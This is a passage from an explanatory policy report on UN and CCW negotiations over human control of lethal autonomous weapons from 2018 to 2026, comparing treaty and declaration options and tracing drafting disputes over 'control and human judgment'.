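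| Hardly any beyond existing law | China in 2018: a ban on using weapons with all five features | None in the UN report | None in the UN report |

Germany's amendment does not appear because it specified neither a standard nor a legal form.

A government that cares most about the families in the tents should therefore consider what each proposal covers before considering its legal form. If states kept to the Franco-German declaration, it would protect the families better than China's treaty, which would not cover the drone.

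### What a treaty adds, and what it may cost

According to Surber, the main argument for a treaty was that everyone would have to follow the same rules. A treaty is also harder to abandon than a national policy such as the Pentagon's directive, which a president can order officials to rewrite within months. A state that wants to leave the CCW must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. This matters because a government under pressure during a war is most likely to want looser rules.

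A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. If the five governments that rejected negotiations stayed out, the treaty would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated. If negotiators tried to include them, those governments could use the consensus rule to delay or weaken the text. SIPRI attributes the deadlock in many CCW discussions partly to states exploiting this rule.

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), points to Article 8 of the convention as a possible way around a veto on starting negotiations. If a state proposes a new protocol in writing and a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Governments that objected to the talks still could not be made to sign the result.

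### Whether a declaration would bring in the main powers

The usual argument for a political declaration is that reluctant powers may accept a text that does not bind them. Governments can also endorse one immediately, without parliamentary ratification. In 2018, however, the states that wanted to keep talking opposed new political restraints as well as legal ones, at least for the time being, according to Surber. The United States had no objection to the form, since it launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023. But American officials wrote that text, and they might not have supported one that demanded human control over final decisions.

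Nobody can enforce a political declaration, and a treaty would also be hard to enforce, because the CCW has no inspectors and outsiders can rarely tell whether an operator approved a particular drone strike. A treaty's main advantages are that its parties have to write the rules into their own orders and training, and that their lawyers can tell a minister that a proposed weapon would be illegal, which is a stronger argument than a declaration would give them.

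### Technical standards and how long they last

Some delegations also supported internationally agreed standards for reviewing weapons. Precise technical requirements are easier to check than a phrase such as "meaningful human control", and the CCW already contains some. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines requires that no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, which can be tested on a range.

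A mine that has passed the test behaves in much the same way wherever it lands, so the figure has remained useful. Target-recognition software changes far more quickly, so a permitted error rate that seems strict when states agree on it might be trivial to meet five years later. Such a limit also would not have revealed the danger in the earlier traffic example, because the recogniser's error rate never changed.

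Governments could keep a treaty from becoming outdated by stating a general duty in its main text, such as a commander's duty to know the target area, and putting the figures in an annex that the parties review regularly. The technology review in the Franco-German proposal could have informed those reviews. This would not settle what the general duty should be, which is what the governments disagreed about.

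### Combining the options

According to the UN report, the options were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". States could have adopted a declaration first and a treaty later, while armed forces improved their weapons reviews. The risk was that governments would stop at the declaration. Those who supported it as an interim step had no way to ensure that a treaty would follow.

Some governments later moved towards negotiations. The *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland declared its supporters "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the group's draft text. In 2018, the campaign had listed Belgium as an opponent, and Switzerland had preferred a declaration.

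## What the group has agreed on control, from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the delegations could not agree on a treaty or a declaration, but they agreed on some conclusions, and the group has added to them since. None of these texts is legally binding. They matter because the United States, Russia and China accepted them along with Austria and Brazil, so they show how much human control all of these governments were willing to endorse.

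### The night of 31 August 2018

The August session ended after one o'clock on Saturday morning. Acheson (2018) recalls in *Mind the downward spiral* that few delegations seemed to have expected to negotiate a set of principles that week. On the Friday, delegations began to realise that the text could affect later talks, and they argued over it into the night.

The United States and Russia argued that human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to human rights and ethics. Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico rejected any mention of the weapons' "benefits". Germany did not want the text to imply that such weapons would one day be used.

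Each side got part of what it wanted. The final UN report calls for "relevant ethical perspectives" to guide the group's work, but the only law it names there is the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. The principles do not mention benefits, although one is that states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law. The first principle refers to the weapons' "potential" development and use, which may reflect Germany's concern.

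### Ten principles about responsibility

The group called the ten principles "possible" and affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". None of them requires human control. They require human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and they require states to operate the weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control". Command and control, the military term for the arrangements through which commanders direct their forces, establishes who gives the orders and is responsible for them, but not what that person has to know about the target.

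The phrase "human control" appears in the agreed conclusions only in descriptions of what some states had proposed. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted to negotiate "meaningful human control", but the conclusions left out "meaningful" when describing their proposal. Yet the chair's annex records that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept. Many of them would presumably have accepted it as a principle, but consensus also required the agreement of governments that disliked the term.

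One conclusion outside the principles comes closer than they do to covering control during use. Human responsibility for the use of force could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation if this were necessary to comply with the law, but only "to the extent possible or feasible". The word "could" makes intervention optional, and feasibility depends on how the weapon was built. The conclusion therefore doesn't require intervention if, for example, a drone has no radio link.

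A state that relied on programmed control could therefore satisfy all ten principles. It would have to review the drone's legality, assess the risks during development, consider safeguards against hacking and put a responsible officer in charge. That officer could launch the drone without looking at recent pictures of the valley, because the principles add no separate duty to check them. The launch might still break the law of armed conflict, which the first principle reaffirms.

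### From interaction to control, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction. Under this principle, the interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, but it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. States should decide how much interaction is needed by considering the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities.

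Programming is a form of interaction, so this principle does not exclude programmed control. But critics of programmed control can still cite it, because limits that ensure compliance on the open sea may not ensure it in a valley where people live. In practice the principle resembles the American standard of appropriate human judgement and has the same weakness, because the state using the weapon decides what the context requires.

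The group also recognised in that year's report that people have to make certain judgements in good faith, using the information available at the time. The United States and India were still citing this passage in 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The passage protects a commander who made a reasonable mistake, but leaves open how much information the commander should have gathered first.

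By 2023 the group had agreed on limits to a weapon's targets and to the duration and scope of its operation, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. India later pointed out that states were to apply such measures only where necessary. The United States stressed that the agreed conclusions referred to "control" and that the group had never accepted the term "human control".

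### A draft with more detail

The convention's parties decided in 2023 that the group should formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's new chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed a draft called the "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The draft's central phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sweden said this was already a compromise for the many states that had wanted meaningful human control.

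It was unclear what "context-appropriate" permitted. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether the term allowed for people sometimes exercising control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selected a target. This raised the same issue as the 2018 dispute over programming. Delegations were still debating the phrase that September, when 42 states made a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

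The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), gave the phrase some content. States "should ensure" such judgement and control through measures that included the following:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They can do this by limiting its types of target, its duration, its area and the number of engagements it undertakes autonomously.
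- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for example by learning in the field.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it destroys or disables itself.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The second requirement would be hard to meet with programmed control. An officer who has copied last month's boundaries, however precise, cannot adequately anticipate what the drone will do to the families in the tents. Someone would need recent knowledge of the valley, so the draft came close to requiring control over each attack. It did not require control over each target, because it would allow a drone that nobody could recall if the drone shut itself down after forty minutes.

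Under the draft, a weapon also still counted as autonomous if a human had set the parameters of its targets, so a government could not avoid the rules by arguing that its programmers had already chosen the targets. But the text was provisional, and according to its opening lines, no part of it had consensus until all of it did.

### "Control and human judgment"

By July 2026 the main requirement no longer included the term "context-appropriate" or the limit on permissible targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restoring the limit. The ICRC would have restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. The radar trucks in the drone example would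 have been permissible targets with or without that restriction.

Before the group's last session, the chair suggested changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because some delegations thought that putting "human" directly before "control" was ambiguous. In return, a new sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, as long as they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law.

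States disagreed on 1 September over a change to the order of four words, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate. Portugal feared that the new version would allow control without a human in the loop, and Egypt feared that a weapon could pass because of its technical control mechanisms alone. The United States welcomed the change for much the same reason, saying that weapons had contained automated measures of control for decades and that these gave effect to human judgements about the law. It had defended programming on similar grounds in 2018.

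The United States then objected to the condition. It agreed that the law requires people to make good-faith judgements, but not that they must specifically determine that an attack will be lawful, which it thought would not always be practical. It had also been uneasy about "context-appropriate" and wanted the group to list the relevant factors instead. Above all, it did not want control and judgement to become legal standards in their own right.

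Russia did not object to the words "human control", as long as each state could choose its own methods. But it too wanted to delete the condition. It asked who would decide, after an attack, whether someone had forecast the consequences correctly.

That is a weak objection, because the rule of proportionality already depends on the civilian harm an attacker should expect. A court would ask whether the forecast was reasonable, not whether it came true. The condition also separated indirect control from mere programming. If people can control a weapon "indirectly" without having to think about the particular attack, the engineer who wrote its target description years earlier may count as controlling it.

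Israel spoke that day about the definition, which excluded weapons if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined a specific target or group of targets. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if they had also determined the circumstances of the engagement, and the chair had proposed adding the moment of engagement. Israel opposed the chair's addition, arguing that a human had already made "the critical targeting judgment" by choosing the target. Under that reasoning, the rules would not cover a drone sent after one particular truck, however long it searched and even if people had camped beside the truck in the meantime. According to the United Nations, Ireland had called this a loophole the day before, because an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

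### Whether one decision before launch is enough

Ireland also proposed different wording on control, which would require people to keep the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would be lawful, and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Austria likewise refused any wording that suggested a one-off authorisation was enough.

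Ireland said existing practice already met its standard. This is doubtful, because nobody can act on a new judgement once the BONUS shell has released its submunitions. Germany liked most of the proposal but wanted to cut the words about the whole operation, which might imply constant oversight. Without those words, a commander could arguably give effect to a judgement by setting a boundary and a time limit before launch, and the drone without a radio link would be acceptable again.

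The Czech delegation made the clearest case for deciding in advance. It said people could exercise their judgement by setting a weapon's purpose, target profile, area, time limits and conditions for termination before they deployed it. But it added that humans must make the legal assessment and decide whether to use the weapon in a particular operational context. On this view, somebody still has to consider whether the programmed limits suit the place where the weapon will be used.

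Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures were compulsory. Ireland warned that if the measures became mere examples, the text would only restate existing law. South Korea, India, Turkey, Russia and the Czech Republic preferred to treat them as examples. India doubted that forces could always deactivate a weapon in time. Turkey was concerned about weapons that have to defend themselves or finish a mission when jamming cuts off their communications.

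The chair's proposal to drop the limit on the number of engagements divided the states again. Egypt regarded the limit as one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify. The Czech Republic replied that a weapon may have to engage many incoming threats within a very short time. That is true of systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds (C-RAM), but a drone hunting trucks could strike once and then wait for a person to look at the area again. A limit that varied with the weapon could have satisfied both states.

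### The elements adopted in September 2026

On the evening of Friday 4 September, the chair asked the delegations to stop the clock and meet again to finish the report. They adopted it by consensus that night. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries supported it.

A week later the chair described the result to the preparatory committee for the convention's review conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. They also specify how people exercise that control and judgement, and Italy confirmed that this can be "directly or indirectly". This is an advance on the 2018 principles because the group now accepts that responsibility alone is not enough.

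The text lost much of the December draft on the way:

| In the draft of December 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Still in the draft that delegations discussed on 1 September, and not among the gaps that France later listed |
| A limit on the number of engagements | The chair proposed deleting it |
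| A defined perimeter, and only military objects | Gone before the last session |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Still in the draft on the afternoon of 4 September, but absent from the adopted text, according to France |
| A legal review of significant modifications | Absent, according to France |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Absent, according to Panama |
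| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for training and countermeasures | The chair removed it on 3 September |

The United Nations transcript for 3 September records the chair's reason for the last deletion. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name the delegations.

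The group agreed to less on modified weapons than it had in 2018, when it called for reviews of significant changes. The United States said in September that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. This is a serious gap for a drone whose makers can change its list of targets with a software update.

Italy told the preparatory committee that the elements include measures to put control and judgement into practice. Panama thought some guidance on how to do so was missing, so the limits on target, time and area may be less detailed than in the draft.

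The measures for a weapon's design and testing rest on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". The chair chose this wording on 3 September because states can hardly guarantee that somebody understands a weapon. It usefully obliges them to build understandable weapons, but it would not by itself stop an officer who had not done the training from launching one. France also thought technical detail on testing and evaluation was missing.

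Before the group adopted the definition without a vote, the chair read out an understanding that partly determines how it works, according to the United Nations. A weapon falls within the definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended, so a loitering munition with both a manual and an automatic mode would presumably count. The definition covers a weapon that itself chooses among a category of objects, such as any radar truck in the valley, but not one that officers send against a particular formation they have identified. A BONUS shell might therefore fall outside the definition if fired at a column of tanks that an observer is watching, but would fall inside it if fired at a wood where tanks may be hiding.

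A government could argue that programmed control satisfies the adopted elements, since officers who set limits in advance control the weapon indirectly. Turkey put a similar reading on record just before the adoption. It said that references to control and human judgement set no new standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It also read the draft's clause on changing mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand.

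The elements are better read as requiring somebody to judge whether the weapon can be used lawfully in the circumstances, because the group tied control and judgement to compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. An officer who launched the drone on last month's limits would find it hard to claim to have made that judgement, but one who glanced at a recent picture and then sent the drone out for two hours, with no means of recalling it, could claim it quite easily. The elements therefore come closest to the American standard of appropriate human judgement. The United States praised them for explaining why control and judgement are necessary, while Russia repeated its 2018 position that states should choose the forms and methods of control.

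### The review conference of November 2026

The group left the decision about its future to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. By then, supporters of negotiations had a majority. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties to the convention. Panama had suggested exploring the use of Article 8 to convene a negotiating conference.

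Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed that the parties start negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws partly on the Associated Press. The conference decided by consensus, and the proposal failed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

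The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, giving the group a two-year mandate. According to A News, the group is to develop an instrument and recommend what its legal nature should be, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

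The change of verb means that governments will draft rules on control without knowing whether the rules will bind them. Under the seven states' proposal, they would have known from the start that they were writing law. Some may accept stricter wording because they expect a declaration, while others may resist the same wording in case it ends up in a treaty. Turkey had already said on record in September that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. The mandate is still more than the group had in 2018, when Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States blocked everything except further discussion.

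### The General Assembly's votes

In the UN General Assembly, a few objectors cannot block a majority. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution a year later led to informal consultations in New York. In the month before the review conference, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another. The Red Cross, quoted by A News, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

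These resolutions aren't binding, and none defines how much control a person must have. But the Assembly could start negotiations itself, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Even some supporters of a treaty are wary of that route. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate in November, told the preparatory committee that the subject should stay within the convention because moving it elsewhere could deepen divisions between states.
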